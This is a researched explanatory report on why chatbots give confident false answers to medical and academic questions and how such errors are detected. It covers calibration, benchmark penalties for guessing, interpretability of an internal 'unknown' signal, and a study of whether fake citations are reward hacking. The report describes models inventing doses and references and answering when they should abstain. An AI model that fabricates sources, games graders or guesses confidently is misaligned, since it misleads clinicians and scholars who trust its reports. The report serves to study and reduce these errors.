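# Confident errors and knowledge cut-offs in chatbot answers to medical and academic questions: why they occur and how they are detected

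## What counts as a confident error, and four explanations of it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give false, outdated or unsupported answers that read exactly like correct ones. These errors are commonly called hallucinations. In medicine, a hallucination can be a wrong dose or advice that doctors abandoned some years ago. In scholarship, it is often a reference to a paper that does not exist.

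In an invented case, a clinician asks a chatbot for two references and the current first-line treatment (the one to try first) for an infection in an adult with failing kidneys. Until last year the guideline recommended drug A. Then a large trial favoured drug B, and the guideline changed. The kidneys clear drug B from the body, so this patient should get half the usual dose. A good answer names drug B at half dose and cites the new guideline and the trial.

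### How a chatbot produces an answer

Every chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026). The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. If the text so far ends "The first-line treatment is drug", the model might give "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.35. The model doesn't look anything up at this point. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can produce drug A one time and drug B another.

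The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge, fixed body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next token a little better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nobody marks the sentences in that text as true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Its parametric knowledge is what it can then state from its weights alone. That knowledge has a cut-off, the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. The cut-off can be blurred. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on news events from 2021 to 2025 and found several whose knowledge thins out in steps, well before the date the developer gives.

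In a later stage of training, people judge the model's answers, and developers adjust the weights towards the kind of answer people prefer. This turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, but it also produces a tendency to agree with the user. Sharpton and colleagues consider this tendency especially dangerous when a researcher wants criticism.

When the clinician types the question, the model receives it in a context made up of the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and search results. Retrieval means finding documents and adding them to the context before the model answers, and many current assistants search the web by default. Without documents or search, the model answers closed-book. Even with retrieval, the model still predicts tokens and can misread a page in its context. The context may also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, for instance when a search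 returns the new guideline but the weights favour drug A. Researchers call this a context–memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions between documents and from changes in a model's own answers when the question is phrased differently.

### Tone, probability and calibration

OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. A somewhat wider definition, plausible and specific statements that are false or have no support, suits medicine and scholarship better because readers in these fields need the support as well as the claim. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) reviews 21 sources and reports no consensus on the term or its definition, which makes it hard to compare rates from different studies.

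Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that show no sign of doubt. An answer that begins "I am not sure" at least warns the reader to check it. The team audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

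A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Counting abstentions separately from errors makes a large difference to how a model's results look. OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model was right 24% of the time and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer model abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

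A chatbot's assured tone doesn't show how probable the model found its answer. The sentence "The first-line treatment is drug A" reads the same whether the model gave "A" a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. A clinician could ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the reply ("90%") is also generated text and may not match the model's internal probability. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 openly available models, many of them from before 2025, rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared each rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option. At the level of individual answers, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

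Neither kind of confidence is much use to a reader unless it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of answers that are correct. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and averaging the gaps, with each band weighted by its number of answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, verbal hedges such as "probably", and finally the percentages that the models stated.

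Multiple-choice questions make token probabilities look somewhat more useful than they are, since a free-text answer can word the same claim in many ways and has no single probability attached. A high probability also doesn't prove that an answer is true. If nearly all the training text predates the new guideline, the model may give drug A a probability of 0.95 and still be wrong.

Another way to test an answer is to ask again. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their co-author Adam Tauman Kalai and got three different dates, all wrong. Repeating the question exposes unstable errors, which change from one attempt to the next, but it adds to the false assurance when an error is stable and comes back every time. Kim and colleagues reword the question instead. If a rewording that adds no hints brings the right answer, they conclude that the model could access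 the knowledge all along.

### Four ways the answer can fail

The chatbot's answer to the clinician may contain an invented fact. For example, it may correctly name drug B but add that a 21-day course halves the risk of relapse, although no trial has measured this.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this from a test that put similar questions to six chatbots between July and September 2025. Six investigators each entered three cases, asking for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. In one answer, Claude calculated a two-year-old's drug clearance, then gave an hourly infusion rate ten times higher than its own daily dose implied. Hambrick and colleagues worry that visible equations make such a figure more convincing to a hurried reader. Only 37% of all answers acknowledged any uncertainty; Claude's always did and ChatGPT's never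 did.

A chatbot may also fabricate a reference, giving a plausible title, authors and journal for an article that does not exist, even when its advice is good. This differs from citing a real paper with the wrong year or for a claim it does not make. Searching for the title will usually expose a fabricated reference, but only reading the paper will expose a misused one. In the dosing study, the investigators found invented sources in one of the six Claude answers that cited any, and in one of the three Gemini answers whose sources they could trace. They found none from the other four systems, though the numbers are very small.

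A superseded recommendation is harder to spot, because the chatbot may not have invented anything. It might recommend drug A and cite an old guideline that does recommend it. In a real case, Pęzik and colleagues indirectly asked Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for action. The model relied on outdated and less protective US workplace standards, did not mention that the European Union had made this level its limit in February 2024, and did not indicate that its information might be old.

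Finally, the answer may disregard a detail in the prompt. The chatbot names drug B, cites the right guideline and gives the full dose, which would all be correct for some other patient, but it ignores what the clinician said about the kidneys. In the dosing study, ChatGPT gave sources in 14 answers, and in four of them the sources did not fit the patient's age.

An answer can fail in several of these ways at once. Heydari and Alavi divide errors in almost the same way, into factual, reasoning, temporal and citation-related errors, but their reasoning category is broader, since disregarding the prompt is only one kind of faulty reasoning.

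### Why medicine and scholarship are hard cases

Both fields depend on many facts that few texts mention, and models do worst on rare facts. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. Eight models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers put the right disease first in roughly 40% of cases for less rare diseases. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than ten people in a million, none got above 4.6%. Three configurations of the much larger DeepSeek-V4 reached 15.8% to 22.4% on these. Stated confidence stayed far too high on the ultra-rare cases, so a clinician could not use it as a warning. Thin coverage in the training text may not fully explain the gap in accuracy. The gap remained when Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that are mentioned about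 equally often, though they had too few such pairs to be sure.

Medical advice also changes while a model's weights stay the same, so the gap between them grows after release. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this concept drift. The share of advice affected depends on the measure. *Developing a strategy for identifying recommendations prioritized for implementation* classed 425 of 958 recommendations (44%) from Colombia's health ministry and the World Health Organization as outdated. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) drew 16,501 questions and answers from systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, and found that the medical consensus had changed on 512 of them (about 3%). These figures are compatible because a recommendation can be old and still correct. Even the smaller share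 is a problem for clinicians, because they can't tell from a claim's wording whether the consensus has changed.

References make confident errors more harmful, because readers take them as proof and seldom check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 their own questions in March 2024. The answers came with no citation, one or five, and some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, although relevant links raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%, where checking meant only moving the mouse over the number to see the web address. They were paid volunteers with little at stake, so clinicians may well be more careful.

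### Four explanations

The kind of error does not reveal its cause. The answer "drug A" could come from old training text or from an old web page that the search returned. Researchers have proposed four explanations, which imply different remedies.

One explanation is that confident errors come from how models are trained and graded. Pre-training cannot reliably teach arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text, and tests that count only correct answers then favour a model that guesses over one that abstains. OpenAI concludes that the main tests should penalise a confident error more heavily than an "I don't know".

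Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, attribute confident errors to a failure of control. On their account, the model often has an internal signal that it cannot answer, but the signal is too weak to stop it from answering. If so, developers could prevent errors without teaching the model anything new, by using a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) to detect the signal and then acting on it.

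A third possible explanation is that the model accurately reproduces training text that has since become outdated. If so, newer training data or retrieval of the current guideline should help, but rewarding the model for expressing uncertainty should do little, since it may not be uncertain about the outdated answer.

The last explanation is that the model misuses its context, either by overlooking the failing kidneys mentioned in the prompt or by following an incorrect web page despite having learned the correct information. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) found that both correct and incorrect documents swayed the answers of models mostly from 2024. This suggests that better documents, and training models to weigh them, would help more than adding search results.

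## Explanation one: training statistics and grading reward guessing

The fullest case that training and grading cause confident errors comes from Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations*.

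One of their examples of a confident error resembles a fabricated reference. In May 2025 they asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title that would suit a computer scientist, such as "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". All three titles and years were wrong. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard and Llama at MIT.

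### Producing an answer and judging one

The first part of the argument is a proof about pre-training that compares writing a statement with judging whether a finished statement is valid. Writing is in a sense the harder task, because a model that writes only valid statements has in effect rejected all the invalid ones. If a model's probabilities poorly separate valid statements from errors, the model will write errors.

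OpenAI considers every plausible statement on a subject, such as every sentence that gives a birthday for a named person. Each statement is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. A base model, which has been through pre-training but no later training, gives each statement a probability. Its error rate is the total probability it gives to errors, which is how often it would write one. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, and OpenAI expects them to push error rates higher.

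The next step is an imaginary test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model's probabilities supply the answers. If there are 1,000 possible errors, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000, and otherwise counts as an error. The misclassification rate is the share of items on which this rule is wrong. Theorem 1 of the preprint then gives a minimum for the error rate:

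error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

An invented example shows where the terms come from. Suppose there are ten valid statements and 1,000 errors, and the rule wrongly passes 200 of the errors. Each of those has a probability above 1 in 1,000, so together they make up at least 20% of the model's output. Suppose the rule also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model then puts about 30% of its output below the 1 in 1,000 cut-off. The ten valid statements can account for at most 1% of the output there, so errors must account for the other 29%. Adding the 20% above the cut-off, errors make up at least 49% of the output. The formula gives the same result, since the misclassification rate is 25% (half of 20% plus half of 30%), and doubling it and subtracting the 1% gives 49%.

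That 1% is the correction for the ratio of valid answers to possible errors, which is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the correction is about 0.5%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the correction is too large for the theorem to be informative. OpenAI covers multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

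The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off as the gap between the share of the model's output that clears the cut-off and the share of the training text that does. In the example, the gap was zero. A small δ is a weaker requirement than full calibration, which requires confidence to match results at every level. OpenAI argues that pre-training keeps δ small. If too little of the model's output cleared the cut-off, raising all the probabilities above it by a common factor would improve the model's predictions of the training text. Pre-training adjusts the model to make such improvements, so a large gap should not last.

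Some models never make errors, and δ explains why most of them are consistent with the theorem. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) consider a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It makes no errors, yet it fails about half of the Is-It-Valid items because it rejects nearly every valid statement. The theorem doubles that failure rate, which gives a minimum error rate of about 100% before subtracting δ. But all of the model's output is above the cut-off and almost none of the training text is, so δ is close to 1 and the minimum drops to about zero. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would also make no errors, and it would be calibrated, but OpenAI notes that building one would take a prohibitive amount of text.

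### Facts that appear once in the training text

How often a base model errs therefore depends on what it can learn to recognise. A model can learn to reject a misspelling it has never seen, because spelling follows rules, but it cannot work out a birthday it has not read. OpenAI calls such facts arbitrary. For arbitrary facts, the base model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, the model should err on at least about 20% of birthdays.

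The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many questions will concern facts that never appeared. The theorem does not imply that facts appearing only once are lost from the model.

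The full inequality again subtracts δ and a small term for the number of wrong answers. To allow for chance, it also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This last term is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so the result is informative only for a very large body of text. OpenAI also shows that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to this minimum, so the estimate is close to the best possible.

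Drug interactions show the difference between common and rare facts. Many texts mention that taking aspirin with warfarin, a blood thinner, raises the risk of bleeding, so a model has ample opportunity to learn this, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a mistake. But the only record that a seldom-used antifungal raises the blood level of drug B by 140% might be a single case report. Many such pairs will have one report in the training text, and many others will have none. If a fifth of the training statements about such figures concern pairs that appear once, then about a fifth of questions will concern pairs absent from the training text, provided that clinicians ask about each pair as often as the texts mention it. For these, a calibrated base model will mostly produce a plausible percentage, since medical texts give figures far more often than they say "I don't know". Clinicians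 probably ask about rare pairs more often than the texts mention them, because they remember the common ones, and the error rate would then be higher.

Whether two drugs interact at all is less arbitrary. Many interactions depend on which liver enzyme breaks down each drug, so a model could infer an interaction missing from its training data. The theorem therefore applies best to exact figures, dates and references, and less well to the general direction of medical advice.

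Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%, roughly in a straight line. This is half the slope one might expect from the theorem, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

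They also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating some training examples, which concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples cut hallucinations by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. These experiments support the direction of the theory, although Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper for the journal. The results can't be used to predict a chatbot's error rate, because the size of each effect varied widely with the type of model and the data.

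In this framework, a model can misclassify statements because it is a poor fit for the task, as well as because it lacks facts. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The infusion rate that Hambrick and colleagues found to be ten times too high looks more like this kind of failure than a missing fact.

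### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

The theorems concern base models, but people use chatbots that have had further training. OpenAI does not think these chatbots must hallucinate. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The second part of the argument is meant to explain why developers have not trained chatbots to behave more like this program.

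Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by always answering, however unsure it is. OpenAI checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining. OpenAI therefore doubts that adding a few hallucination tests would help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

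The alternative is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A model with a probability c of being right then earns c − L(1 − c) points on average by answering, which is better than abstaining only when c is greater than L/(1 + L).

Suppose a chatbot is 60% confident that drug A is the first-line treatment. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − (3 × 0.4) = −0.6, so the chatbot should abstain. If the test counts only correct answers, the expected score for the same guess is +0.6.

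| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence above which answering pays | Expected score of an answer at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3, the value used in the team's later experiment.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's entrance examination for medical schools and in earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI also proposes that testers state the confidence threshold in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and that they do this in the main tests as well as in specialised ones. When the penalty is unstated, a cautious model does best if it is high and a bold one if it is low. Stating the threshold means a single model can do best at every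 penalty level by adjusting when it answers.

The right penalty for real use is harder to choose. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which hardly matters in casual conversation but can matter greatly in a hospital that uses it to match a patient to a treatment. OpenAI accepts that penalties based on real harm are impractical for general tests, but considers even somewhat arbitrary thresholds useful as long as they are given to the model.

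### Stating the penalty in the question

The *Nature* paper tests this proposal, called an open rubric, on the questions of SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced this test, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, hired trainers wrote the 4,326 questions. Each has one indisputable answer that should not change over time, and most had to make GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 hallucinate. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, SimpleQA error rates don't show how often chatbots err in ordinary use, and because the answers should not change, the test cannot detect outdated medical advice. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains that Google later produced a cleaner version by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key.

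OpenAI's *Reproducing the experiments* describes how the researchers put all 4,326 questions to four frontier models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a closed rubric, the prompt contained only the question, while an open rubric added the scoring system, with a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for an error. The researchers ran each condition with and without a consistency check, which runs each question twice and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the two attempts disagree. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

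Horokh and Rizzo report that all four models abstained more often when the prompt offered credit for it. The consistency check also increased abstention. It reduced hallucinations but lowered accuracy, because some discarded answers were correct. The check improved a model's net score with open rubrics but worsened it with closed rubrics.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the check can only lower the score, since each correct answer it discards loses a point and each error it removes gains nothing. With a penalty of 9 points, removing one error makes up for discarding nine correct answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check even if it removed many more errors than correct answers. Like any method that repeats the question, the check catches only errors that change between attempts.

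The experiment also shows that some guessing depends on how confident a model must be before it answers, because a single sentence in the prompt changed how often the models abstained. It does not establish that accuracy-based tests taught them to guess. Other experiments try to separate guessing caused by a model's inability to recognise what it doesn't know from guessing caused by an incentive to answer anyway.

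### Where current models stand

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) took up OpenAI's argument and built a test that penalises errors. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to test facts that only an expert would know. One question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult males. Models answer without looking anything up. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong.

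A grading model sorts the answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Three measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The net score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

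Scores are now far higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong, while the other 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, though because both published numbers are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the test, at 4%.

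Fable's hallucination rate of 57% is the share of wrong answers among only the questions it failed to answer correctly. Of its answers that were either fully right or wrong, about 87% were right. A very knowledgeable model fails few questions, so the same number of wrong answers produces a higher rate. A model with 40% accuracy that also answered 12% of questions wrongly would have a rate of only 20%, because it would have failed 60 of every 100 questions instead of 21. The questions a strong model fails are also the hardest ones. Even so, Fable answered those questions wrongly more often than it declined to answer, despite the instruction to answer only if confident.

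Carbon's wrong answers make up at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share. Carbon also answers fewer questions correctly. Its accuracy can be no higher than about 66%, because the three highest net scores all belong to versions of Fable and the third is 64. Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable would score about 43, and Carbon would overtake it with any accuracy above roughly 49%. With a penalty of 9, Fable would score about −29, which is worse than refusing every question. These calculations reuse answers given under the existing instructions, and Fable might well abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty.

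A small model can also know relatively little and still refrain from guessing. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), has a hallucination rate of 8%, just behind the two best Gemini configurations. This fits OpenAI's view that avoiding hallucinations does not require a large model.

A model's overall score may not reflect its performance in medicine. In the November 2025 results, the top models in the six domains came from three different developers. Artificial Analysis also shows domain results relative to the other models tested, so the model with the highest health score is the best of the group but not necessarily safe. The test is of little help with superseded guidelines, because fewer than 2% of the original questions had answers that first became available in 2025.

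Memorising the public questions does not seem to have inflated the scores. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

### From base models to finished chatbots

The mathematical result is weakest for the chatbots that people use. It gives a useful minimum error rate only when δ is small, and later training can make δ large. OpenAI reprints charts showing that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of later training that rewards preferred answers. Models from 2024 were also overconfident on SimpleQA, where The Decoder reported that their accuracy was consistently below their stated confidence. For such models, the theorem permits an error rate of zero. They still make errors because miscalibration reduces errors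 only when it moves probability away from false statements, as in Miao and Kearns's experiment. The theorem therefore explains why a chatbot starts out with a tendency to invent facts, but the grading argument is needed to explain why that tendency persists after later training.

Grading has a limited effect if a model's confidence is unreliable. A chatbot that is 95% confident in a wrong dose will state that dose under any of the penalties in the table. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested on ultra-rare diseases were badly overconfident, and stating a threshold would not by itself have made them cautious when they were likely to be wrong. Developers would also have to train models to abstain in those cases.

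Some evidence suggests that test designers have taken up the argument. Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination on Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal test, even if the work meets every other criterion. Developers have also responded, at least in what they measure. Horokh and Rizzo report that in 2026 Anthropic used an evaluation that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for an abstention.

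It is less clear that penalties have made models more willing to abstain. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8 in November 2025, which implies that about 31% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was about 49%. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers, but its hallucination rate, about 57%, is no lower. The questions have changed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain seems to come from greater knowledge. A developer can raise a net score with a penalty of 1 by teaching the model more facts, without making it more cautious. Google's recent models are different. In 2025 Jackson and colleagues singled out Gemini 2.5 Flash for a high hallucination rate that cancelled out its good accuracy, and a year later Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on the test.

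## Explanation two: the model registers its ignorance and answers anyway

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model more cautious only if something inside the model distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. According to the second explanation, many models contain such a signal but often answer despite it. Suppose a clinician asks for the dose of a drug that the training text barely mentions. Part of the model's internal activity marks the drug as unfamiliar, but the model states a dose anyway.

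### Finding the signal and changing it

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. To look for a signal of not knowing, they compare the activations for subjects the model knows with those for subjects it doesn't, and search for a pattern that appears in only one group. Then they strengthen or remove the pattern while the model is running. If this makes the model switch between answering and declining, the pattern influences that decision.

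Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2, all small models from 2024. They asked for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known subjects, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smallest model, the main "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

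Strengthening that feature made the chat version of the smallest model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature led the model to invent facts about a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

The researchers found these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Later training therefore seems to have connected an existing signal to the words "I don't know". This fits the statistical account of pre-training, in which a base model could carry such a signal and still guess.

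Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. By default, one group of features pushes the model to reply that it lacks information, whatever the question. When the model recognises a subject, "known answer" features suppress that default. Claude therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a person it has no information about. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features, Claude replied that Batkin plays chess.

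The mechanism can also fail without researchers intervening, if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and Claude declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them enough. A request for trials by a prominent cardiologist could go wrong in the same way, because the model may recognise the name without being able to supply a particular reference. The interventions required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

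### The commit–abstain circuit

Nguyen and colleagues built on this work in September 2026 by studying the decision to answer, whatever the subject. They measured it just before the model produces its first token. At that point the model has a raw score, called a logit, for every possible token. Some tokens begin an abstention, such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers treat all others as the start of an answer. The commit–abstain margin is then:

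margin = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

A positive margin favours answering. On one question with no known answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the leading answering token was about 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining token.

The team tested ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three collections of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one collection, the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer. In another, the accompanying passage does not contain the answer, and in the third, the researchers had removed a document needed to work it out. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Margins were lower on unanswerable questions for every model and collection, so the models registered some difference. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 11% of the unanswerable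 questions for the best model and 41% for the worst.

To find the responsible parts of the model, Nguyen and colleagues attached a dial to every attention head (a component that carries information between positions in the text) and every MLP sublayer (a block that processes the information at each position). They first adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they applied pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. Most dials moved. The few components whose dials resisted make up the commit–abstain circuit, which contains between 2% and 12% of a model's components (median 5.2%).

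The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers and those that promote abstaining in later ones. Even when a model abstains, the push towards answering builds through roughly the first 80% of the layers before a correction reverses it. When the model wrongly answers, the correction is too small to reverse that push.

The interventions support part of this account. Removing the abstaining components caused more switches from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than from answering to abstaining (7.8%). Amplifying them up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that they declined by almost as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying the components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions.

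The label "commitment-promoting" is less apt, because removing those components made the models less cautious rather than more. 31.7% of responses switched from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% switched the other way. The models also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components apparently push the models to answer, but also carry much of the information needed to decide well whether to answer.

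The best evidence for a failure of control comes from a small classifier that reads the circuit's components separately. Across the ten models, the margin alone gave the right decision 69.2% of the time and the classifier 81.4%. The classifier also reduced wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7%, so it did not simply abstain more. A similar classifier that read an equal number of components from outside the circuit was right 69.4% of the time. The circuit therefore contained useful information, some of which the models lost when they summed the components' contributions. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples, and the models may not have been able to use the same information unaided.

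Nguyen and colleagues limit their claim to unanswerable questions, which include requests for a trial that nobody has run. A question about the first-line treatment for an infection has an answer, so their findings don't explain why a chatbot would name drug A when the guideline recommends drug B.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

If a model can abstain but doesn't, training may have rewarded it for answering. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined this possibility for references. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. If the people or programs that grade answers prefer those with sources but never check the sources, an invented source scores as well as a real one. Naboulsi publicly registered the predictions and analysis before testing any model.

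The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third ask for well-known works, a third for real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and a third for works that do not exist. A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure work and cannot correctly supply a nonexistent one, so if inability alone caused fabrication, the model should behave similarly on both. Naboulsi predicted that if reward was responsible, fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure works during later training.

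That prediction failed. The study compared 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from three series released in 2024. On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in finished ones, but it rose about as steeply on well-known works. It rose more slowly on nonexistent works, perhaps because it was high from the start. With 12 checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the estimated effect was then slightly in the opposite direction.

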